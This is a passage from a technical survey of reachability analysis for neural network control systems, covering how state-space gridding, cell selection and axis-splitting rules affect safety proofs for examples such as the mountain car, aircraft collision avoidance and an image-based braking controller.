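Gridding the whole state space gives a looser reachable set here than using no grid. Mapping that last result back onto the cells would widen it again, to 0.75.

Spurious transitions from a cell to itself are especially harmful because the cell, once reached, stays in every later reachable set. If a coordinate increases by v at each step, a cell that spans [a, a + h] in that coordinate moves to [a + v, a + h + v]. This still overlaps the original cell unless v is at least h, so slower motion requires smaller cells.

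Julian and Kochenderfer met this problem with the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to gain momentum. They wanted to prove that the car reaches the top from every starting state. The proof fails if any cell is its own successor, because the analysis cannot rule out that the car stays there forever. So they kept dividing such cells until none remained, which left 341,523 cells in total. The grid is uniform over most of the state space but much finer at low speeds, at the bottom of the valley, and at a point on the slope where the engine barely overcomes gravity.

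The proof succeeded for the undisturbed car. The method could also guarantee arrival under throttle disturbances up to 0.25, while in worst-case simulations the car still arrived with a disturbance of 0.5. The paper attributes part of this gap to over-approximation and says smaller cells should narrow it.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Early large applications of both kinds of grid were in aircraft collision avoidance, where neural networks can replace lookup tables too large for older onboard computers. Julian and Kochenderfer studied a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. Its state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's own climb rate, the seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. They divided relative altitude into 230 intervals, with finer ones near zero, and climb rate into 43. Combining these with 41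 countdown values and nine possible previous advisories gives 3.65 million cells. Checking whether the network could issue each of the nine advisories in each cell took 32.8 million queries and 175 CPU-hours, or about 0.02 seconds per query.

The analysis proved that the aircraft are never within 100 feet of each other vertically when they lose horizontal separation, as long as the pilot reacts immediately and keeps accelerations within assumed limits. A grid over the whole state space suited this problem because the countdown and the advisory take only discrete values, so mapping them back onto cells adds no error. The countdown also falls by one each second, so no cell can be its own successor.

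Claviere, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, put a grid on the initial set. They analysed a system that turns an aircraft left or right, starting from the moment when it detects an intruder at the edge of its sensor range. A single box around all these initial states was too coarse to prove safety. They cut the possible positions and headings of the intruder into 198,764 boxes and treated each as a separate verification problem, so that many could run in parallel. When a box failed, they bisected it and tried again, which was a first step towards choosing which cells to split. They proved 90.3% of the initial set safe. Most of the encounters that the analysis could not settle had an intruder approaching from the left.

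A grid on the initial set avoids mapping back onto cells, but the number of sets can still grow during the run. This controller chooses among five turn rates. If several are possible within one box, the analysis must follow each separately, and the number of boxes can multiply at every step. Claviere and colleagues limit this growth by merging the boxes that lie closest together, which brings back some of the excess that splitting had removed.

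### The image-based braking system

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applied a grid over the whole state space to a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle ahead. The state has only two variables, distance (0 to 60 m) and speed (0 to 30 m/s), but the controller receives a camera image. Nobody can write down the set of all possible camera images, so Cai and colleagues trained a second network to generate an image from the distance and four random inputs. The image generator and the controller together form one network that maps the state to a braking force. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce within set limits, but not necessarily every image a real camera might take.

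One study divided the states into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and ran 5,000 simulations from each cell. With the controller acting 20 times a second, simulations from 3,463 cells led to a collision. The remaining 6,537 cells were candidates for a safety proof. To classify them all together, the method works backwards through the graph of transitions between cells. It starts with the set of unsafe cells and adds every cell that has a transition into the set, repeating until there are no more to add. The cells left outside the set are safe.

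This first analysis proved none of the candidates safe, not even a car that is almost stationary and 60 m away. In the cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speed, a car travels at 0.3 m/s or less, so it moves at most 15 mm in one step of 0.05 seconds. That is enough to overlap the next cell, so the method counts that whole cell as reachable, and one step later the cell after it. In the graph, the car therefore crosses a 0.6 m cell every 0.05 seconds, a speed of 12 m/s, and hits the obstacle after about five seconds. A real car moving at 0.3 m/s or less would cover at most 1.5 m in that time.

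Cai and colleagues reduced this effect by unrolling. They joined two or three copies of the image generator, the controller and the plant into one larger network, bounded the result with the verification tool α,β-CROWN, and mapped it back onto cells only at the end. They also tried slower controllers, which act 10 or 5 times a second. In the table, the time between mappings is the number of unrolled steps divided by the control rate. (An appendix table in the paper swaps the labels for 5 and 20 Hz, and the figures below follow its main text.)

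| Control rate | Steps unrolled | Time between mappings (s) | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 20 Hz | 2 | 0.10 | 384 |
| 10 Hz | 1 | 0.10 | 390 |
| 20 Hz | 3 | 0.15 | 2,669 |
| 5 Hz | 1 | 0.20 | 2,859 |
| 10 Hz | 2 | 0.20 | 2,892 |
| 10 Hz | 3 | 0.30 | 5,739 |
| 5 Hz | 2 | 0.40 | 5,883 |
| 5 Hz | 3 | 0.60 | 6,035 |

With this arrangement, the number of proved cells depends almost entirely on the time between mappings. Two unrolled steps at 20 Hz do as well as one at 10 Hz. The slower controllers drive slightly worse, with 3,521 unsafe cells at 10 Hz and 3,617 at 5 Hz, but are much easier to verify. A controller with a different architecture, a transformer, gave nearly the same counts at 10 Hz (390, 2,890 and 5,707). For this grid, the spurious transitions affected the results far more than the details of the network did.

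Unrolling more steps would help further, but the combined network grows with each step, and Cai and colleagues stopped at three. The three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours for the first controller and 3,609 for the transformer. The 374 GPU-hours amount to about 135 seconds per cell, compared with less than 0.02 seconds for Reach-LP on the double integrator. Their appendix gives the 374-hour figure for the 10 Hz version, although *Closing the Loop* quotes it for 20 Hz.

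At 20 Hz, 3,868 cells remained unresolved: simulations found no collision in them, but they had not been proved safe. In 2026, *Closing the Loop* proved 1,116 of these cells safe, using 120 GPU-hours for its image-based experiments. A simple calculation settled 1,105 of them without analysing the network. Drag slows the car at every step even if the controller never brakes, so a cell is safe if the car would stop in time without braking. The other 11 needed bounds on the controller. The remaining 2,752 cells are still unresolved, and some may be unsafe, since 5,000 simulations can miss a collision.

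## Choosing which cell to split next

A uniform grid makes every cell equally small, although only a few cells determine how wide the result is. For the double integrator with the linear controller u = −0.5p − v, the true position interval after two steps is [0.688, 1.031]. With four cells, two of the computed intervals, [0.703, 1.000] and [0.719, 1.016], already lie inside the true one, so splitting those cells again cannot tighten the result. All of the excess comes from the other two cells, whose intervals, [0.625, 0.922] and [0.797, 1.094], each extend 0.063 beyond the true one. Halving only those two cells along the position axis gives [0.656, 1.063] with six cells, while a uniform 4 × 4 grid gives the same interval with 16.

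In practice, the true interval is unknown, so a partitioner needs some other way to recognise the cells that matter.

### Simulation guidance

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, use simulations for this. They adapt an older search from interval arithmetic, the Moore–Skelboe algorithm, to bound the output of a neural network:

1. Run the network on random or evenly spaced inputs and draw the smallest box around the outputs. This is the sample box.
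2. Compute an output set for the whole input set and put the pair on a list.
3. Take a cell from the list. If its computed set lies inside the sample box, keep the set and never split that cell again.
4. Otherwise, bisect the cell, compute a set for each half and put both on the list.
5. Stop when the cells reach a chosen minimum width. Return the union of the sets that were kept and the sets still on the list.

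Step 3 works because every sampled output is a true output, so any box that contains all true outputs also contains the sample box. A set inside the sample box therefore cannot enlarge the final box.

The guarantee still holds with sampling, because the cells cover the input set and a sample never replaces a computed set. If the samples miss the extreme outputs, the sample box is too small and the algorithm splits some cells unnecessarily. With a single sample, almost no cell would pass the test in step 3, and the method would produce a nearly uniform grid.

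The printed pseudocode contains an error that breaks the guarantee. It removes a cell from the list before checking the cell's width, and if the cell is too small to split, the loop ends without putting it back. The union then omits that cell's set, so an implementation has to put the cell back.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts the position of a two-joint robot arm from its joint angles. With 1,000 simulations and a minimum cell width of 0.01, the method needed 397 cells and 0.14 seconds, while a uniform grid of the same fineness needed 16,384 cells and 4.4 seconds. Both gave the same output box to four decimal places.

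The two methods agree because both split the cells that determine the outer box down to the same size. Interval bounds never loosen on smaller cells, so the cells that simulation guidance leaves unsplit would have stayed inside the sample box even if they had been split.

The argument applies only to the outer box. Inside the box, the union of the cells' sets is coarser than with a uniform grid. This matters if the reachable set is bent and an obstacle lies in the bend, because the sample box then covers the obstacle and the algorithm stops splitting cells whose sets overlap the obstacle.

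For closed loops, Xiang and colleagues repeat the procedure at every control update. They split the set of possible network inputs, merge the results into one range of control inputs, and pass this range to a separate tool that bounds the plant's motion. In their example, a car follows another that brakes suddenly. With updates every 0.2 seconds and 100,000 simulations, they proved that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. However, merging the cells at each update discards the connection between state and control, so the plant's bounds are loose in the same way as those from the control-range method.

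### Splitting the cell that protrudes furthest

Simulation guidance identifies the cells that may need splitting but does not rank them. According to the 2020 paper by Everett and colleagues, the original method takes the most recently added cell. That cell may not affect the current outer boundary, because another cell's reachable set extends further. Their greedy variant always splits the cell whose reachable set extends furthest beyond the sample box.

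In a comparison on a random ReLU network with two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and two outputs, written (2,50,2), each method had two seconds of computation. The error is the extra area of the computed convex hull as a fraction of the true area. The greedy method with CROWN used 280 cells and had an error of 0.018, which is 79% below simulation guidance with CROWN and 95% below the original simulation guidance with interval bounds. These percentages imply errors of about 0.09 and 0.36 for the two older methods, so better bounds and better cell selection each cut the error by a factor of four to five.

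An adaptive variant first grows a cell around the sampled input whose output is nearest the middle of the sample box, enlarging the cell for as long as its computed set stays inside the sample box. It then divides the remaining inputs into at most four rectangles and applies the greedy method to those. On the same network it used 275 cells and reached the same error, so the gain was negligible.

The greedy rule can measure distance from whichever boundary the user needs. In a collision-avoidance problem with two moving agents, a network estimated the values of 11 possible actions, and only the lower bounds on these values mattered. The other agent's position was uncertain by 0.5 m in each direction. Choosing splits to tighten the lower bounds made the agent less cautious, and it reached its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9 and still avoided the other agent.

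Everett and colleagues also compared the selection rules with a fixed budget of 100 propagator calls. The table gives the errors with CROWN, averaged over ten random networks of each type.

| Network | Output shape | No splitting | Simulation guidance | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,100,2) | Box | 3.29 | 0.0123 | 0.0532 |
| (2,100,2) | Convex hull | 1.55 | 0.109 | 0.0665 |
| Two inputs, many layers of 100 | Box | 242,000 | 0.203 | 0.118 |
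| Two inputs, many layers of 100 | Convex hull | 574 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| (4,100,10) | Box | 4.0 billion | 817 | 552 |

For the box around the outputs of the (2,100,2) network, the greedy rule's error was more than four times as large as that of plain simulation guidance. On the deeper network, the greedy rule's error was about 40% smaller than that of simulation guidance. Across all propagators and output shapes, the greedy rule gave the smaller error in 23 of 27 comparisons. It did worse in the other four, which were all on the (2,100,2) network with linear bounds and did not involve the convex hull.

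The one-neuron loop x − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] shows one way the greedy rule can fail. Suppose we use the propagator that relies only on the control range, and the simulated states start at −0.9, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7. They move to −0.9, −0.3, 0 and 0, so the sample box is [−0.9, 0], while the true image is [−1, 0]. After the first split, the bound for the cell [−1, 0] is exact, but it extends 0.1 beyond the sample box. The greedy rule first splits the cells to the right of zero because their sets extend further. Once those cells are 1/16 wide, their sets extend only 0.0625 beyond the box, so the rule next splits [−1, 0], even though its bound is already exact.

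Splitting that cell never lowers the upper bound from 0.0625. Whichever piece contains −1 still extends 0.1 beyond the sample box, so the rule keeps selecting it. Simulating the endpoint −1 at the start would have prevented this. The paper does not explain the four losses, but this kind of stalling is a possible cause, since it begins only when the bounds are nearly tight.

### The greedy rule in a closed loop

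Everett and colleagues adapted the greedy rule to neural feedback loops in their 2021 paper. The cells now divide the initial set, and each propagator call covers the whole horizon:

1. Draw random initial states and simulate the loop from each of them.
2. Draw a sample box around the simulated states at each time step.
3. Run the propagator on the whole initial set and put the cell on a list, together with its sequence of computed sets.
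4. Take the cell whose set extends furthest beyond the sample box, for example at the final time step.
5. If the cell's sets lie inside the sample boxes at every time step, keep them and do not split the cell again.
6. Otherwise, bisect the cell, run the propagator on both halves from the initial time, and put both on the list.
7. When the list is empty or the computing budget runs out, take the union of all remaining and kept sets at each time step.

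The published pseudocode for the 2020 version contains the same error as Xiang and colleagues' pseudocode. In the 2020 version, the error leaves out the cell that protrudes furthest. The 2021 version avoids this by checking the stopping condition before removing a cell.

Step 4 still requires choosing how to rank the cells. Ranking them by their sets at the final time step suits a proof that the loop reaches a goal. But if the loop passes an obstacle halfway through, this ranking may delay splitting the cells with the loosest bounds near the obstacle.

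### Branch and bound with Lipschitz constants

The greedy rule stalled in the example because the sample box never changed. Branch and bound avoids this by updating its samples during the search. It solves a separate minimisation problem for each side of the output box, such as finding the lowest position the next state can have.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the quantity J being minimised can change. Between any two states, J differs by at most L times the distance between them. The value at the centre of a cell is an upper bound on the minimum, since the minimum cannot exceed a value that J actually takes. The lower bound is

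J(centre) − L · d / 2

where d is the length of the cell's diagonal. No point of the cell is further than d/2 from the centre, so J cannot fall below this value.

The search keeps the lowest upper bound found so far. It discards any cell whose lower bound is above that value, because the minimum cannot be there. It then splits the cells with the lowest lower bounds, up to 512 at a time, each along its longest edge. The search ends when the lowest lower bound and the lowest upper bound differ by less than a tolerance ε.

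One example is J(x) = |x − 0.35| on [−1, 1], which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly. Its minimum is 0 and its Lipschitz constant is 1.

| Splits | Remaining cell | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | −0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 1 | [0, 1] | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 2 | [0, 0.5] | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | [0.25, 0.5] | −0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

Each split halves the gap and eliminates half of the remaining interval. Ten splits reduce the gap to about 0.001, while a uniform grid with the same bounds would need 1,024 cells to reach that gap. Functions with several nearly equal minima are harder because the search has to keep cells around each minimum.

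The double integrator shows a similar saving. Over five steps, the method solves 20 minimisation problems, one for each side of each box. In total it needed 1,100 branches for ε = 0.1, 4,300 for 0.01 and 8,800 for 0.001, so making the tolerance 100 times smaller increased the number of branches eightfold. In two dimensions, a uniform grid would need 10,000 times as many cells for the same change, because it can guarantee a gap of ε only if the cells' diagonals are at most 2ε/L.

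Entesari and colleagues tried two ways of discarding cells sooner. Bounding four sub-cells of each cell, to look one level ahead, reduced the number of branches at the finest tolerance to 5,200 but made the program slower. Training a network with a smaller Lipschitz constant reduced that number to 2,900 and also saved time.

A semidefinite program computes a certified value of L for each direction and time step. This value remains valid on all smaller cells, so bounding a new cell takes only one evaluation of the closed loop. However, L does not improve as the cells shrink, and the bounds converge with order 1 even for smooth networks.

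The certified gap applies to a single time step. After each step, the method encloses the result in a new box, rotated to fit the simulated states, and starts the next search from that box. The tolerance ε therefore limits the error that each search adds, but not the total excess width after five steps, which also includes the wrapping effect.

### Searching over the whole trajectory

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) describes DeepNNC, a tool that avoids wrapping by treating the state at time t as a function of the initial state. DeepNNC simulates the loop from chosen initial states and never encloses intermediate states in a box.

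With one uncertain variable, the tool evaluates this function at the ends of each interval and draws a line downwards from each value, with a slope equal to the Lipschitz constant. The height at which the two lines meet is the lower bound for the interval. The tool selects the interval with the lowest bound and splits it where the lines meet, not in the middle. With several variables, it nests one search inside another, so each evaluation in the outer search requires a complete inner search.

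Unlike ReachLipBnB, DeepNNC estimates the Lipschitz constant from its own samples. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring samples and multiplies it by a factor greater than 1. The lower bound is valid only if this estimate is large enough. Zhang, Ruan and Xu call the method sound at every iteration, but their proof depends on this condition.

The slope estimate fails for the function |x − 0.35| on [−0.65, 1.35]. The function equals 1 at both ends, so the estimated slope is zero, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero. The lower bound is then 1, equal to the smallest value sampled, and the search stops immediately although the true minimum is 0. Setting a minimum slope would prevent this failure, but the search could still miss a narrow dip between samples. Poor samples can therefore invalidate the proof in DeepNNC, whereas in simulation guidance they only waste time.

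### Stopping rules

All of these methods need a stopping rule. Xiang and colleagues use a minimum cell width, which limits the number of cells but guarantees little about the tightness of the result. For ReLU networks, their theorem bounds the excess width by the cell width times the product of the norms of the weight matrices. With three matrices of norm 10, a cell width of 0.01 guarantees only that the excess width is at most 10.

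A limit on running time or propagator calls suits a robot that has to finish the analysis before its next decision. It doesn't guarantee tightness, but the union is valid whenever the program stops. DeepNNC combines a tolerance with a maximum number of iterations per variable, so it may stop before reaching the tolerance. ReachLipBnB's gap measures how much one side of the box could still improve with further splitting, so a stopping rule based on it is the most informative of these for a single step.

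None of the rules takes into account the property that the user wants to verify. In the robot-arm example, safety required the horizontal coordinate to stay within [−14, 3] and the vertical one within [1, 17]. The computed ranges were [−12.03, 1.12] and [2.84, 14.89], which leave a margin of at least 1.84 on every side, so a coarser partition might have been enough to prove safety.

### Splitting only near the unsafe set

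A verifier checking a specific safety property can stop splitting a cell once its computed reachable sets are disjoint from the unsafe set, even if those sets are loose. It splits only cells whose sets intersect the unsafe set, and it simulates trajectories from initial states in those cells to look for a real violation.

For the double integrator, suppose that positions below 0.65 are unsafe at step 2. Of the four cells at the start of this section, only the one with the interval [0.625, 0.922] touches the unsafe set. Halving it along the position axis raises its lower bound to 0.656, which proves safety with five cells. The loose upper bound of another cell does not matter. If the limit is 0.68, closer to the true minimum of 0.688, the proof takes four successive bisections and eight cells. If the limit is 0.70, no amount of splitting can prove safety because the loop is unsafe, as shown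 by a simulation from the corner p = 2.5, v = −0.25 that reaches 0.688.

ReachLipBnB can stop early in the same way. If J must stay above zero, a lower bound of zero or more proves the property, and a negative upper bound comes with a state that violates it. Claviere and colleagues used property-driven splitting, bisecting only the aircraft encounters they had failed to prove safe. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) also uses the safety property to choose the direction of the cut.

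The drawback is that the resulting sets may be very loose away from the unsafe set, so checking a new obstacle can require more splitting. The search can also run indefinitely if the true reachable set just touches the boundary of the unsafe set, so practical tools still need a time limit or a minimum cell width.

CORA, the toolbox that proved both navigation cases in *Closing the Loop*, combines simulation with splitting. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three other tools on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. CORA usually starts with random simulations. If one violates the specification, CORA confirms the violation with a reachability computation for that run, because an ordinary simulation does not prove it. If none does, CORA tries to prove that the system meets the specification.

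If the proof fails on the whole initial set, recursive splitting repeats the attempt on smaller and smaller parts. On the navigation benchmark, the robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. CORA could prove this for the ordinary controller only with recursive splitting, which took 412 seconds. The proof for the controller trained to be robust took 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach, another tool in the comparison, also splits the state set, using branch and bound. It has a separate component that searches for violations by sampling.

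A tool also has to distinguish a failed test that means "no" from one that means "undecided". Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues explain in *Manual* that a "false" result from CORA's test for whether one set lies inside another could mean either. The 2026 version adds a certificate that distinguishes the two.

For networks without a plant, CORA can use the property more directly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version that splits both the inputs and the ranges of individual neurons. This version also repeatedly encloses the inputs that might lead to an unsafe output, so it can focus the analysis on that part of a cell.

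Some users still choose the splits themselves. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes dividing the initial set along one state variable and combining the resulting reachable sets, because CORA could not handle the whole set at once. The analysis still needed time steps of 0.01 seconds to keep the sets from growing uncontrollably, and some runs took more than eight hours.

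## Choosing the axis along which to split

Once a partitioner has picked a cell, it must choose an axis to cut. The simplest rule is to bisect the cell along its longest side. ReachLipBnB does this, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) used the same rule for branch and bound over a network's inputs. The rule requires no information about the network. It also eventually shrinks every side of a cell, so the convergence results for small cells apply.

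The longest-side rule is flawed because a side's length doesn't measure how strongly the bound depends on that variable. Which side is longest can also depend on the units. If a vehicle's position is uncertain by 0.2 m and its heading by 0.1 radians, the rule splits position. If heading is measured in degrees, its uncertainty is 5.7, and the rule splits heading instead.

### The sensitivity score

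Linear bounds show how strongly the result depends on each variable. Suppose the upper bound on the next state is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b. Across a cell of widths w₁ and w₂, the first term varies by |a₁|w₁ and the second by |a₂|w₂. These products are the sensitivity scores of the two axes, and the rule splits the cell along the axis with the higher score.

With coefficients (4, 0.1) and widths (0.5, 2), the scores are 2.0 and 0.2. The rule therefore splits the set along x₁, although the set is only a quarter as wide in that direction as in the other.

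But a high score does not guarantee that a cut will tighten anything. Let the next state be

4x₁ + 0.1(x₂ − ReLU(x₂))

with x₁ in [0, 0.5] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. If the lower line of the ReLU has slope 0, the upper bound is 4x₁ + 0.1x₂, which has exactly the coefficients and widths above. Its highest value is 2.1, while the true maximum is 2. Cutting x₁ leaves the union's upper bound at 2.1, because the half with the larger values of x₁ has the same ReLU error as before. Cutting x₂ at zero makes the ReLU linear on both halves and gives exactly 2.

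The term 4x₁ contributes most of the width but none of the excess, because linear bounds reproduce a linear function exactly. Splitting can reduce only the relaxation error, which here depends only on x₂. The longest-side rule would have chosen x₂, but only by luck. When the sensitivity rule is applied repeatedly to the cell with the highest bound, the scores for x₁ are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so it makes four useless cuts along x₁ before it cuts along x₂.

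Those cuts can still help to prove a property. Suppose next states above 2.05 are unsafe. After the first cut, the half with x₁ below 0.25 has an upper bound of 1.1, so the verifier can discard it. The half that contains x₁ = 0.5 stays unproved until the verifier cuts x₂.

### Gradients in ReluVal

ReluVal (Wang et al., 2018) computes its score from the network's gradient. The slope of a ReLU is 0 if its input is always negative on the cell and 1 if it is always positive. For an unstable neuron, whose input can take either sign, ReluVal uses the interval [0, 1]. Multiplying these slopes by the weights, from the output back to the input, gives an interval for each input that contains the gradient with respect to that input everywhere on the cell. An input's score is the largest absolute value in its interval times the width of the input's range. Interval analysts call this product the smear,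 and used it in optimisation well before neural network verification.

In the aircraft example from the same paper, the scores are 1 × 2 = 2 for distance and 2 × 4 = 8 for approach angle. The angle has the higher score, and bisecting it was enough to prove the property. Bisecting the distance instead would give only [1, 21], which still exceeds the limit of 20. The score works well here partly because plain interval evaluation overestimates even linear functions, so a wide, influential input causes much of the overestimate.

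Unlike the formula in the text, the printed algorithm multiplies the width by the upper end of the gradient interval without taking an absolute value. An input whose slope lies between −5 and −4 would then score lower than one with no influence, so an implementation should follow the formula.

Wang and colleagues compared their rule with bisecting the inputs in a fixed order, but not with bisecting the longest side. Their rule reduced the average depth of the search tree by about 11% and the running time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can shorten the running time this much because each additional level can double the number of cells.

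The gradient interval can also make some cuts unnecessary. If it shows that the output only rises or only falls as an input increases, ReluVal replaces that input's range with its two endpoints. This reduced the average running time by another 17%. In the example above, ReluVal would replace the range of x₁ with 0 and 0.5, leaving only x₂ to cut.

### Shadow prices

Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, argue that gradient scores can be counterproductive. The bound on the gradient may be very loose, and even where the network reaches it, it may do so only in a tiny part of the cell. Since the error comes from the relaxed ReLUs, they estimate how each cut would change the relaxation:

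1. For every neuron, solve two linear programs to find the lowest and highest input, l and u, that it can receive on the cell.
2. Find out how fast l and u would change if one face of the cell moved inwards. In economics, such a rate is called a shadow price, and solvers return the ones for the first layer along with the solution. For deeper layers, the method also accounts for changes in the relaxations of earlier neurons.
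3. For each axis, use these rates to estimate l and u after one face has moved to the middle of the cell.
4. Add up |l| · u over all neurons that would still be unstable, and cut the axis with the smallest total.

Each term in the sum is twice the area of the triangle that the relaxation adds to the ReLU. In the two-axis example, the only neuron has l = −1 and u = 1. Cutting x₁ leaves the total at 1, but cutting x₂ reduces it to 0, so this rule gives the correct axis, x₂.

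Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared shadow prices with the gradient rule on ten properties of ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Shadow prices were faster on eight of the properties, by 8% to 64%. The largest saving came on the third property, where the search tree shrank from 464 nodes to 164. On the eighth property, which they checked on just one network, the tree grew from 95 nodes to 245 and the run took 22% longer. Neither rule finished the seventh property within three hours. They did not test splitting along the longest side.

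One weakness is that step 3 assumes constant rates, although moving a face halfway across the cell is a large change. Another is that the sum weights all neurons equally, even those whose errors hardly affect the output. Everett and colleagues also note that the rule chooses the axis along which to split a given cell, but not which cell to split.

In BernBRS, Albool and Shoukry score each neuron by its error, the vertical gap between its two bounding lines, multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to that neuron. BernBRS compares neurons and input axes by how much each cut should reduce the gap between the final bounds. If an axis scores highest, the tool bisects it. Otherwise, it cuts the input ranges of several neurons at once, separating a narrow central interval from the values on either side. It nests these cuts so that p neurons produce at most 2p + 1 pieces, instead of the 3^p produced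 by combining every choice.

### Trial splits

A partitioner can also compute the bound after each possible cut instead of estimating it. It bisects the cell along each axis in turn, bounds both halves, and records the worse bound. It then makes the cut with the best recorded bound. In the two-axis example, the worse half has an upper bound of 2.1 after a cut along x₁ and 2.0 after a cut along x₂, so the partitioner cuts along x₂.

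Testing a split along each axis before choosing one is called strong branching if the tests use the verifier's full bounding method. *Verified SHAP* (2026) splits input features to bound how much each one contributes to a network's output. It traces strong branching to work from 1995 and implements it alongside a version that needs less computation and a smear rule.

Smart branching reduces the computation needed to choose an axis. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) try a split along each axis and bound the two halves with a fast formula that takes one backward pass through the network. They rank axes by the worse of the two bounds, but note that the better bound or the product of the two could be used instead. They then run the slower linear programs only on the two halves from the chosen axis.

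Unlike the ReluVal and shadow-price papers, the smart-branching paper compares its rule directly with splitting the longest side. On 20 ACAS properties, smart branching reduced the number of cells by about a factor of ten. The average time per cell was 1.81 seconds, against 2.11 for the longest side, so the trials added no noticeable time to that of solving the linear programs. On the full set of 188 properties, smart branching solved 98.4% within an hour. Reluplex, the best of the existing tools in that test, solved 79.3% within two hours.

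Trials add a greater computational burden when the propagator itself is fast. In a closed loop, each trial covers the whole horizon, and testing n state variables takes 2n runs. The partitioner can keep the two runs for the axis it chooses, so a cut takes n times as long as with a rule that needs no trials. For the quadrotor of Everett and colleagues, with six state variables and 0.11 seconds per run, a cut takes 1.3 seconds instead of 0.22. Trial splits then save time only if they reduce the number of cuts more than sixfold.

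Shortlisting candidates reduces this computation. Filtered smart branching, a rule for choosing which neuron to split, uses a quickly computed score to select a few candidates and runs trial bounds only on those. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it as a special case of lookahead, in which the verifier simulates further splits before committing to one. The same filtering would work for input axes, with the sensitivity score used to select candidates.

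### Input splitting in α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Cai and colleagues used for the braking system, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply it to control problems. The user writes the plant, the controller and the condition to prove as one function F, which must be positive on a box. The verifier then runs branch and bound with affine lower bounds on F, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once.

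Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose the axis, smart branching and a naive rule that cuts the longest side. They say that users often prefer smart branching but that it is not always better.

The name "smart branching" now refers to a different calculation than it did in 2019. According to *Closing the Loop*, smart branching on inputs typically uses the coefficients of the linear bound that the verifier has already computed for the current box. This makes it similar to the sensitivity score. It requires no trial runs, but it can fail in the same way as that score when the largest coefficient belongs to a variable that causes no relaxation error, which may explain why splitting the longest side sometimes works better. A fast rule also suits a verifier that handles thousands of boxes in parallel, because a slow one would hold up the whole batch.

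### When to split neurons instead

All of these rules become less effective as the number of inputs grows, and *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the efficiency of bisecting inputs drops drastically. Bunel and colleagues saw the same effect on image classifiers with 784 inputs, where choosing one split requires computing 1,568 trial bounds. Smart branching on inputs did far worse on these classifiers than a general mixed-integer solver. Their best method instead split unstable neurons into negative-input and positive-input cases, and scored all neurons in one backward pass.

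Factors other than the number of inputs also matter. In another of their experiments, on small networks with 5 to 25 inputs and strongly correlated neurons, the two input-splitting methods were the slowest. On the ACAS networks, by contrast, splitting neurons had little advantage over cutting the longest side. The controllers in most reachability benchmarks resemble the ACAS networks, with few inputs and moderate size. Cutting the state also keeps every cell a box, which splitting neurons usually does not.

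### Scores for a closed loop

The rules so far score the inputs of a single function. In a neural feedback loop, the initial state affects the final bound through every intermediate state and control input, so a score based on one step can rank the axes wrongly.

The double integrator with the controller u = −0.5p − v shows this. After one step, the position is 0.75p + 0.5v. The initial box has width 0.5 along both axes, so the scores are 0.375 for position and 0.25 for velocity. After two steps, the position is 0.3125p + 0.375v, because the controller cancels part of the effect of the initial position. The scores are now 0.156 and 0.188, so velocity ranks first.

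Yet velocity is the wrong choice for a propagator that encloses the state in a new box after every step:

| Cut | Cells | Computed position, step 2 | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | [0.563, 1.156] | 0.25 |
| Velocity | 2 | [0.563, 1.156] | 0.25 |
| Position | 2 | [0.625, 1.094] | 0.125 |
| Both | 4 | [0.625, 1.094] | 0.125 |

Splitting the initial set along velocity does not tighten the reachable set, and splitting along position alone tightens it as much as the 2 × 2 grid does. The initial position affects both the position and the velocity at step 1, and enclosing the state in a box discards the resulting dependence between them. The initial velocity affects only the position at step 1, so it creates no dependence for the box to discard.

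Scoring the axes by the gradient of the computed bound gives the right choice. When the propagator fits a new box after each step, the computed width at step 2 is 0.8125 times the initial width in position plus 0.375 times the initial width in velocity. Position scores 0.406 and velocity 0.188, so position ranks first. A useful score for a closed loop therefore has to trace the bound that the propagator computes back through every step and box.

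CLIPPER, the verifier that *Closing the Loop* introduces, chooses each split with a rule called MUNI. MUNI joins copies of the controller and the plant, one for each time step, into a single graph. A backward pass from the final bound then gives the gradient of that bound with respect to every state variable at every time step and every neuron's input. The magnitude of each gradient serves as an estimate of how much splitting there would improve the bound, and CLIPPER splits where the estimate is highest. It splits the range at its midpoint, or at the nearest grid line where it has bounded the plant's nonlinear terms on a grid.

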